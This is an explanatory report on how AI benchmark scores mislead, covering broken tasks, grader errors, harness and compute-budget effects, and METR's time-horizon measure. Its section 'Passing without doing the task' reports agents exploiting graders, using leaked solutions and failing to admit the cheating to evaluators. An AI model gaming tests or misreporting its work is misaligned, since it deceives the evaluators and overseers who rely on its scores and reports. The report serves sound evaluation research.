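In the February post, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks, also drawn from the history of real software projects. OpenAI later audited that test too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

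The best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, which human reviewers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. On others, the model may have guessed a hidden requirement or remembered it. Contamination seemed rarer than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Still, high scores on both benchmarks would provide much less evidence than two independent results.

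### Wrong verdicts on agents' work

Grading is harder when an agent uses a computer, because there may be many acceptable ways to finish a task. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged each run from its screenshots and actions. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

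They concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task and the grader rejected its work. For example, one agent correctly listed the five book recommendations the task asked for and got no credit. In another 4.7% of the runs, the task was impossible. One such task asked for the battery level on a virtual machine with no battery information.

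The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs from WorkArena, which tests office workflows, but 5 among 23 from WebArena, which tests work on websites. These samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. Judging the verdicts was also difficult. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts marked wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the reviewer.

Suppose an agent is credited with completing 40 of 100 tasks, but graders wrongly rejected 10.7% of the other 60. The agent then completed about 46, if all 40 passes were deserved. The audit can't confirm that they were, because it covered only failures.

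Other audits have looked for errors in both directions. *Veritas (2026)* checked the graders for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. For 27 tasks, it produced either a wrong answer that the grader accepted or a correct one that the grader rejected, and confirmed each case by running the grader. In *VeriCUA (2026)*, an automated checker disagreed with the official verdict on 81 of 814 recorded runs. A different model then judged the disputed runs without seeing either verdict. It agreed with the checker on 37 of the 57 from OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks. The checker and the second judge were both language models, so this is weaker evidence than running a grader on a known answer.

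Even a correct pass/fail result can hide large differences in how well models did a task. Dong, Zhan and Hu ran four models on 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work through a command line. They kept the original tests but also recorded the quantity each test measured, such as how fast a program ran. Three of the models tied on passes. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, all three passed every time, but Claude Opus 5's typical solution was 10.9 times faster than the starting code, while the other two models' solutions were 1.3 times faster.

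A pass/fail score treats a model that barely passes the same as one that passes by a huge margin, even though the two results give different evidence about ability. Parikh and colleagues criticize medical tests with a single cutoff for the same reason, and recommend a separate likelihood ratio for each range of results. Raising the pass mark doesn't solve the problem. When Dong, Zhan and Hu rescored a programming-contest benchmark so that only beating the human winner counted, 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on everything. The higher mark separated some of the best models but hid all the differences among the weaker ones.

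### Passing without doing the task

An agent can sometimes get credit by exploiting a weakness in the test. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to look for such weaknesses. The agent scored about 100% on six popular agent benchmarks, 98% on another and 73% on the eighth, without solving any tasks.

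A perfect score from an agent like that has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because the agent gets it with or without the ability. But the researchers built the agent to exploit the benchmarks, so their result shows that the benchmarks could be exploited, not that any published score came from exploitation. To judge a published score, a reader needs to know how often ordinary models exploit tests without being told to.

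How far one score should change a belief about a model depends partly on how often models cheat on the test, which varies a great deal. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of runs succeeded because the agent found a leaked solution, for instance on the internet, and at least 0.2% because it exploited a weakness in the grading. On one of the center's own cybersecurity tests, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded by exploiting the grading. The true rates may be higher, but rates like those on SWE-bench Verified would hardly change a score. At the other extreme, Buntz cites a 2025 finding by the evaluation organisation METR that models exploited the scoring in every run of certain research tasks where they could see the scoring program.

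The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked attempted to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tests. It counts any action outside the task's rules or scope as cheating, even if the attempt fails or the model did not mean to deceive anyone. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that staff read the records by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published results. Asking the models was not a reliable substitute, because they did not consistently admit to what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

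A result can depend heavily on how evaluators count cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours with them counted as successes, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) with them left out. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A reader who saw only one of the estimates could not have known how much it depended on the treatment of cheating.

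### When one result is strong evidence

One result can settle whether a system has an ability if a system without it would almost never produce that result. Suppose an AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for 30 years, and a proof checker, a program that tests every step against the rules of logic, accepts the proof. The system can't have memorised the proof, because none existed, and it can't have guessed thousands of steps by luck. The likelihood ratio for the claim that the system can produce this proof is enormous, so even someone who had thought the claim very unlikely should now believe it.

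A proof checker compares the proof with a formal version of the theorem, so someone has to make sure that the formal version matches the intended theorem. This is a practical problem when there are many formal statements and few people to read them. *Vero (2026)*, a benchmark in which agents write software and prove that it works, includes a way to report faulty specifications. Its designers warn that some specifications can pass automatic checks and human review even though no program could satisfy them. The statement of a famous conjecture is usually much shorter than a software specification, and many experts know what it should mean.

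The proof is much weaker evidence of how reliably the system can do such work. If its developers tried 500 open problems and solved one, its success rate was 0.2%. If they tried only one and solved it, the rate is probably higher, but a system with a 5% success rate would still solve its first problem one time in 20. Developers are more likely to announce a success than the failures around it, so the number of attempts matters as much as the proof. The amount of computing the system used and the amount of help people gave it also matter.

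The proof also doesn't show what else the system can do. A mathematician who proved the same theorem could probably also teach a course and plan a year of research, because these abilities tend to occur together in people. We need separate evidence that they occur together in an AI system. The proof is very strong evidence that the system can prove this one theorem, good evidence that it can solve similar problems in the same field, and much weaker evidence that it can run a business, where no program can check each decision.

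A single failure can be just as decisive against a claim that something never happens. One invented court case refutes a vendor's claim that its legal-research tool never hallucinates, although it doesn't show how common hallucinations are. A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability altogether, because the grader, the harness or too small a budget may have caused the failure.

The company could therefore offer stronger evidence than its 92% in science by publishing the full record of its model running one real project alone, from the first decision to the final result. If checks confirmed the record, it would show that the model can run such a project. A customer would then want to know how many other projects the model had tried.

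## How the setup and the compute budget change a score

To run a model on an agent test, someone has to put it in a harness and set its inference budget, which is the limit on tokens, time or money for a task. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write. The score therefore depends on the model, the harness and the budget. A model that scores 30% may lack the ability, or it may have had a poor harness or run out of tokens.

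### One model under many settings

Even a simple question test can be run in different ways. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, compares four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions. Each program words its instructions differently, and the programs also differ in their default temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. When Epoch AI varied the wording and temperature for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences weren't statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same program varied about as much.

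The firm that serves the model can matter far more. Many firms sell access to the same downloadable models, and Epoch AI tested several models through different firms, averaging four runs for each. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond with some of the 15 firms serving it and below 40% with others. Some firms rejected requests because of traffic limits, and others returned empty or shortened answers. Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if errors persisted after three retries, so the lowest scores mostly reflect the firm's service. It normally resolves such errors before publishing a score, so the experiment shows what can go wrong.

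Epoch AI considers the harness the most important setup choice in agent tests. Changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. All three differences are larger than the seven points that the company in the earlier example presented as progress.

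### Harness effects and ordinary noise

Many harness comparisons run each model and harness pairing only once, so chance may explain part of the difference in scores. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 customer-service tasks in one harness and 6 in another. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11 tasks in one run and 13 in a repeat run with nothing changed.

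Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effects of changing the harness or the model with the variation between reruns. They ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did a typical change of harness. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%. No harness was best overall.

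Some pairings of model and harness still produced large effects. With Qwen3.8-27B on 445 other tasks, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. The limit ended 34 runs, 33 of which failed. With a higher limit, passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This fits the explanation that the cutoffs lowered OpenCode's score, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

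These results are compatible with Epoch AI's, because 11 and 15 points were the largest gaps for two particular models, and a harness can make a big difference to one model without being better in general. Both gaps are larger than the 6-point spread that, according to Liu and Han, earlier researchers found among ten reruns of one setup.

Internet access is another part of the setup. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the web, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts they fetched the original fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and disconnected the agents from the internet.

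### What larger budgets revealed

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AISI studied how scores change with the compute budget in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added AISI's existing results from two cybersecurity tests. When a run grew too long for a model to take in at once, the harness replaced the older parts with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs on the five main benchmarks they were told whether each answer was correct.

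| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget, in tokens | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Where scores levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Earlier for the two oldest models; most newer ones were still improving |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Above the usual budget for most models |
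| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six models were still improving |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Varied between models |
| HealthBench (hard medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | Within the usual budget for all six models |

McFadyen and colleagues treated a score as level when it rose by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. The gain on TerminalBench looks small because the tokens increased only from 7.3 to 10 million. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 tasks.

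AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the shorter cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Newer models usually gained more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues investigated why on six of the benchmarks, excluding The Last Ones because it is a single task. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six and solved them more consistently on all but HealthBench, but they used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. So they gained mainly because they could do something useful with the extra tokens, while an older model that is stuck just uses more of them. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early,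 apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability.

A small token budget also hides the largest gains of newer models, which are on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs scales with the time a skilled person needs, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore takes an agent roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For the best models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the time horizon at 80% success was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget.

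Part of the growth in token use may come from longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from a rise in the compute a model uses for each hour of equivalent human work. Only a rise in compute per hour of human work makes a model more expensive relative to the person it might replace.

AISI's curves probably overstate what models would do without help. They count a task as solved once any submission is correct, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one, so the curves can't fall. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Feedback also raised scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether they were right and 8.3 when they didn't. But the study used one simple harness for the five main benchmarks,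 and a better one might have produced higher scores.

### Runs that end too early

When a budget stops a run, the evaluator learns only that the model had not finished by then. Statisticians call this a censored observation. If a five-year medical trial ends while a patient is alive, the researchers know that the patient survived at least five years, and it would be wrong to record a death on the last day.

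*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) describes three attempts by one language model to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. The first gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens, and the second gave a wrong answer, 353, after 3,032. The third was still checking whether 43 divides the number when it reached the 4,096-token limit. Most benchmarks would give the second and third attempts the same score, although nobody knows how the third would have ended.

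For a budget of b tokens, the chance of success has two parts:

P(correct within b) = P(finished within b) × P(correct, given finished within b)

If unfinished runs count as wrong, a model that finishes 40% of its runs and gets 90% of those right scores 36%. A model that finishes every run and gets 36% right has the same score, but a larger budget could help only the first model. Counting only finished runs would raise the first model's score to 90%, which is probably too high because easy tasks tend to finish first.

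An unfinished run isn't evidence of hidden ability either. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents tried to build cheap tools that could do a task as well as the model itself. A budget of 5 million tokens stopped 21 of the 60 runs. Repeating those 21 and letting them go over budget reduced the number of runs that fell short of the model's own performance only from 48 to 47.

*Reveree* (2026), which tests the ability to work out what a program does without its source code, reports a similar result. Half of the 852 failed runs had used up their budget, yet raising it from $3 to $5 per task turned only 14% of one Claude model's failures into successes. But $2 is a modest increase, and some of the runs that still failed had used up the larger budget too. On The Last Ones, a much larger budget turned failure into success. An evaluator has to rerun the unfinished tasks with more tokens to find out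 whether a larger budget would help.

### How two models can swap places

Suppose an evaluator gives models A and B the same 100 tasks with five different budgets. The numbers are invented, and each letter marks a model's score:

```
65% |                                  B
60% |                          B
55% |                  B
50% |                  A       A       A
45% |          A
40% |  A
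35% |          B
30% |
25% |  B
    +---------------------------------------
       1M      3M      10M     30M     100M
             budget per task (tokens)
```

With 1 million tokens, A leads B by 40% to 25%. A works quickly but soon runs out of tasks it can solve, while B works slowly and keeps making progress. B overtakes A between 3 and 10 million tokens and leads by 65% to 50% with 100 million. A is the better choice for someone with a tight budget, and B for someone who can pay for long runs.

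Suppose that in the smallest test, A solved 40 of the 100 tasks, gave wrong final answers on 48 and ran out of tokens on 12. B solved 25, got 15 wrong and ran out on 60. With unlimited tokens, A could score anywhere from 40% to 52%, and B anywhere from 25% to 85%. The test shows that A is better with 1 million tokens, but not which model is better with more.

The ranking of real models can also change with the token budget. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. With a budget of 256 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6%. With 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS was first with 92.3%, and LLaMA was no longer in the top two.

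Models sometimes answered a question correctly with a smaller token budget and incorrectly with a larger one. This happened on roughly 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, even after the researchers excluded answers that the limit had cut off. The models were fairly small and had at most 4,096 tokens, so the percentages may not apply to agents that use millions, but they do show that a model's true score can fall as its budget grows.

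### What counts as a fair test

Evaluators disagree about whether to test all models in one harness or each model in a harness that suits it. With a shared harness, they can see which model does better under the same conditions. Epoch AI considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually enough for this. It warns that adapting the harness to each model makes direct comparison difficult and risks tuning the harness to the test.

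The main objection is that a shared harness may suit one model better than another, as OpenCode did. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much this matters on nine agent benchmarks. They use a measure of reliability that runs from 0 to 1. For rankings of models, it is

reliability = M / (M + T/n + H/h + E/(n × h))

Here M is the variation from lasting differences between models, T is the variation from models suiting particular tasks, H is the variation from models suiting particular harnesses, and E is the remaining variation. The test has n tasks and h harnesses. If M and H are equal and there are two harnesses, adding tasks can't raise reliability above 1 / (1 + 1/2), or about 0.67, because it doesn't reduce H/h.

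Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84. The estimates for models are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, but they are still a good reason to compare models in several shared harnesses.

Testing a model with a harness suited to it instead measures what the model can do when people use it well. Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code for that purpose. A safety evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network also needs this kind of test, because an attacker would choose the best harness available. But a gap between two products' scores may come from their engineers' work on the harness, so it doesn't show which model is better.

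Models sometimes rank the same in a shared harness as in their developers' own harnesses. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on AI research tasks in a shared harness, in each developer's own harness and in OpenCode, and the order of the models was the same in all three setups.

Equal budgets are also hard to define because token prices differ between models. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) set limits in dollars, from $1 to $50 per task, and the low limits hurt models with expensive tokens most. A token limit would have treated those models better, but it would not have reflected what customers pay.

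The company's claim that its model is ready to run projects alone is about how customers would use it, so the relevant test uses the product they would buy and a budget they would pay for. To support a claim that the new model is better than the old one, the company should run both in the same harnesses with the same range of budgets. Readers often can't tell which kind of test produced a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported evaluations on their seven benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget.

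## Why answering questions and carrying out a long plan can come apart

A better harness or a larger budget can raise an agent's score, but a science quiz still doesn't test how well the agent can run a project, because it leaves out most of what makes a project hard.

### What a long plan demands

Suppose the company asks its model to organise a scientific conference for 300 people over six months. The situation keeps changing, partly because of the model's own decisions, so the model has to keep track of how much money is left, which rooms are free and who has agreed to speak. Some steps depend on others. The model can't invite speakers before it has a date, and it can't print the programme before they accept. Feedback often arrives late. If the model books a hotel that is too small, nothing goes wrong until the fifth month, when registrations pass the hotel's capacity and the alternatives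 are full. The model also has to notice its mistakes and recover from them. If it gave the speakers a wrong date, it has to discover this, write to all of them and find out who has already bought a ticket.

A task can take a lot of work without requiring a long plan. METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could work on them in parallel. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

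### Planning, execution and recall

An agent that fails to organise the conference may have planned badly or carried out a good plan badly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. Knowledge is information about the steps and how to combine them. In the paper's example, an agent booking flights might plan to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. The agent could write this plan and then lose track of which flights it had checked, or it could check every flight perfectly while following a plan that left out the discounts.

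An agent can also produce a good plan from memory. Conference checklists are common on the web, and a model trained on hundreds of them can write another without working anything out. To tell planning from recall, an evaluator could change the problem so that the usual order fails, for instance with a venue that confirms a date only after the main speaker has signed a contract. A model that can plan should schedule the speaker's contract before the venue, while a model that relies on recall will probably still put the venue first.

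A quiz can test knowledge, and some planning if it includes problems like the one about the venue, but not execution over hundreds of steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. Those models were much weaker than today's, but such a gap would let quiz scores rise while agents still failed at long tasks.

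### How a rising total can hide missing planning

Masking happens when a rise in a combined score hides a lack of improvement in one of the abilities it measures. For example, a test might have 80 knowledge items and 20 planning items. The old model gets 70% of the knowledge items and 20% of the planning items right. The new model gets 95% of the knowledge items right, but its planning score is still 20%. Its total score is 80%, up from the old model's 60%, although it plans no better. The table includes two other models for comparison.

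| | Knowledge items right (of 80) | Planning items right (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| New model | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| New model, if it had lost all ability to plan | 76 | 0 | 76 |
| Old model, if it had become excellent at planning | 56 | 19 | 75 |

A model that had lost all ability to plan would still beat the old model by 16 points. It would even beat a model that had gone from 20% to 95% on planning. The change in the total is

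change in total = 0.8 × (change in knowledge) + 0.2 × (change in planning)

so a point of knowledge counts four times as much as a point of planning. Equal weights would not solve the problem, because the new model's total would still rise, from 45% to 57.5%.

Reporting the two scores separately would show the gap, but 20 items are too few to measure planning well. At 20% correct, the standard error is about 9 points, so a modest improvement in planning could easily go unnoticed. Planning has no weight in the company's science test.

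This arithmetic shows that masking is possible, but finding out how often it happens requires data on real models.

### How small errors compound

A long plan can fail even when an agent is good at every step. Suppose that a plan has n steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p regardless of the others, and that a single error ruins the plan. The chance of success is then

P(success) = pⁿ

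The agent has even odds of completing the plan when pⁿ = 0.5, which gives n = ln(0.5) / ln(p). That is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and about 693 for p = 0.999.

| Success per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at 80% success | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

A quiz score can also hide a large gain in the ability to carry out long plans. The 99.9% agent can complete plans ten times as long as the 99% agent can, but on a quiz of 200 single steps they would score about 199.8 and 198, a difference that could easily be chance. If two answers in the key were wrong, the better agent would score about 99%.

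Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore give an illusion of slowing progress. In this model, the longest plan that an agent has even odds of completing doubles in length whenever p rises to its square root, as it does from 99% to 99.5% and again from 99.5% to 99.75%. The gain on a short test halves each time, so quiz scores would seem to flatten while plan length grew exponentially. A large gain from a lower starting point can help much less with long plans. An agent that improves from 70% to 95% per step still has about even odds of failing within 14 steps.

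### What if agents recover, or errors come in groups?

The formula assumes that agents never repair their errors. If an agent repairs a share r of them, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error is (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors is therefore as likely to finish a long plan as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none.

Checking can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that models prompted to reconsider an answer sometimes change a correct one to a wrong one, and recommends recording these changes as well as the corrections. If the agent in the example made 1% of its correct steps wrong while checking them, about 1.1% of all steps would end up wrong, slightly more than with no checking.

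The formula also assumes that steps fail independently. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the others. Its average accuracy is 99%, so the formula predicts that it would complete only 5% of 300-step plans. It would complete about 50%, because all its errors fall in half of the tasks. But if each error makes further errors more likely, an agent can do worse than its first-step accuracy would suggest.

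### An experiment with a running total

To test execution by itself, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total after those two words is −18. The list of words is the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge a model needs.

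In one test, seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in less than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance of an error-free run would have fallen to half only after about 69 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, a difference that a single-step test would have missed because most of the models started out about equally accurate.

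The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. The growing length of the conversation might have lowered their accuracy, or their earlier mistakes might have led to new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a record with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length accounted for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased. Three much larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, but they also got worse as the errors increased.

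Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns largely by predicting how a text continues, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes may be another mistake. The researchers controlled the errors, so their experiment is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, at least in this task. They also report the effect in three agent benchmarks that are more realistic.

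"Thinking" models, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer, did not show this effect. The Qwen3 thinking models were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewards success, which may make them less inclined to continue a pattern. They also don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, and they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting earlier turns reduced the effect in ordinary models too, so the harness can influence whether errors spread.

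In another experiment, the models received many words at once and had to give the correct sum at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle at most six words. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

Thinking models solved short puzzles but failed on longer versions, and some researchers concluded that the models can't really reason. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models must have known the correct plan, because they followed it for many steps before failing. The addition experiment shows that a model can fail on a long task even when it is given the plan, though it doesn't show what went wrong in those puzzles. An agent that fails to organise the conference may therefore be failing at execution, in which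 case better planning would not help.

Doing well on the running total doesn't show that an agent can manage real work, which has many possible actions and often several good plans. The scoring also gives no credit for repairing a mistake.

### METR's time horizon

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR's time horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure, with 50% as the main success rate.

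METR first pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent on every task, usually six times, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with h = 8 hours and β = 1 would complete 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

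Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and better logical reasoning, tool use and adaptation to mistakes.

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish much faster. METR compares agents with skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who knew it well would need less time.

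The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of how much planning it requires. A task may take eight hours because it has 200 easy steps, or because it depends on one difficult idea. A model that has learned the idea from a textbook could complete the second kind of task, and so raise its measured time horizon, without planning any better.

The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. So for most tasks of this length, GPT-5's success depended more on the task than on luck.

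### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. If an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human work, success follows the compounding formula, with minutes in place of steps:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / h)

The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it.

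METR originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 0.25. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites METR's later figures for the same model, about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The predicted ratio lies between these two, so results for a single model are too noisy to test the prediction.

People's results did not fit the formula. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant risk of failure predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed steps, or that the group mixed people of different ability.

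In February 2026, Ord gave up the idea of a constant risk. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible formula:

P(success) = e^(−(t / λ)^k)

Here λ sets the timescale. If k is 1, the risk is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

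How the risk of failure changes during a task greatly affects estimates at high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, its 99% horizon is about nine minutes under constant risk, but about 30 seconds with k = 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability, although much useful work requires it.

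The apparent fall in risk may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard half of its tasks and 16 hours on the easy half. It would complete 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, a 45% success rate at four hours would imply about 20% at eight. The risk therefore seems to fall, even though it is constant within each task. This happens because easy tasks make up a larger share of the successes as tasks get longer.

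Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that curves like METR's and Hamilton's cannot rule out a risk that rises during a task. Running each task twice provides more information. If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, both runs succeed as often as a single run does. If it has the same chance on every task of a given length, the rate at which both runs succeed is the square of the single-run rate.

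Zhao applied this to METR's data. For five frontier models in METR's original release, the results did not fit an average risk that stays constant or falls as a task goes on. In the newer release, the conclusion depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also had to assume that runs of the same task are independent and that long tasks don't vary in difficulty more than short ones, which the data can't confirm. Errors that cause more errors could explain a rising risk, but Zhao notes that human time may just be a loose measure of difficulty. Settling the question would require testing agents on the same realistic task at several lengths.

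### The newest estimates and their critics

During 2026, the best models began to exceed what METR's tasks could measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of its upper limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set. The token budget and the treatment of cheating can also change an estimate a great deal.

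METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

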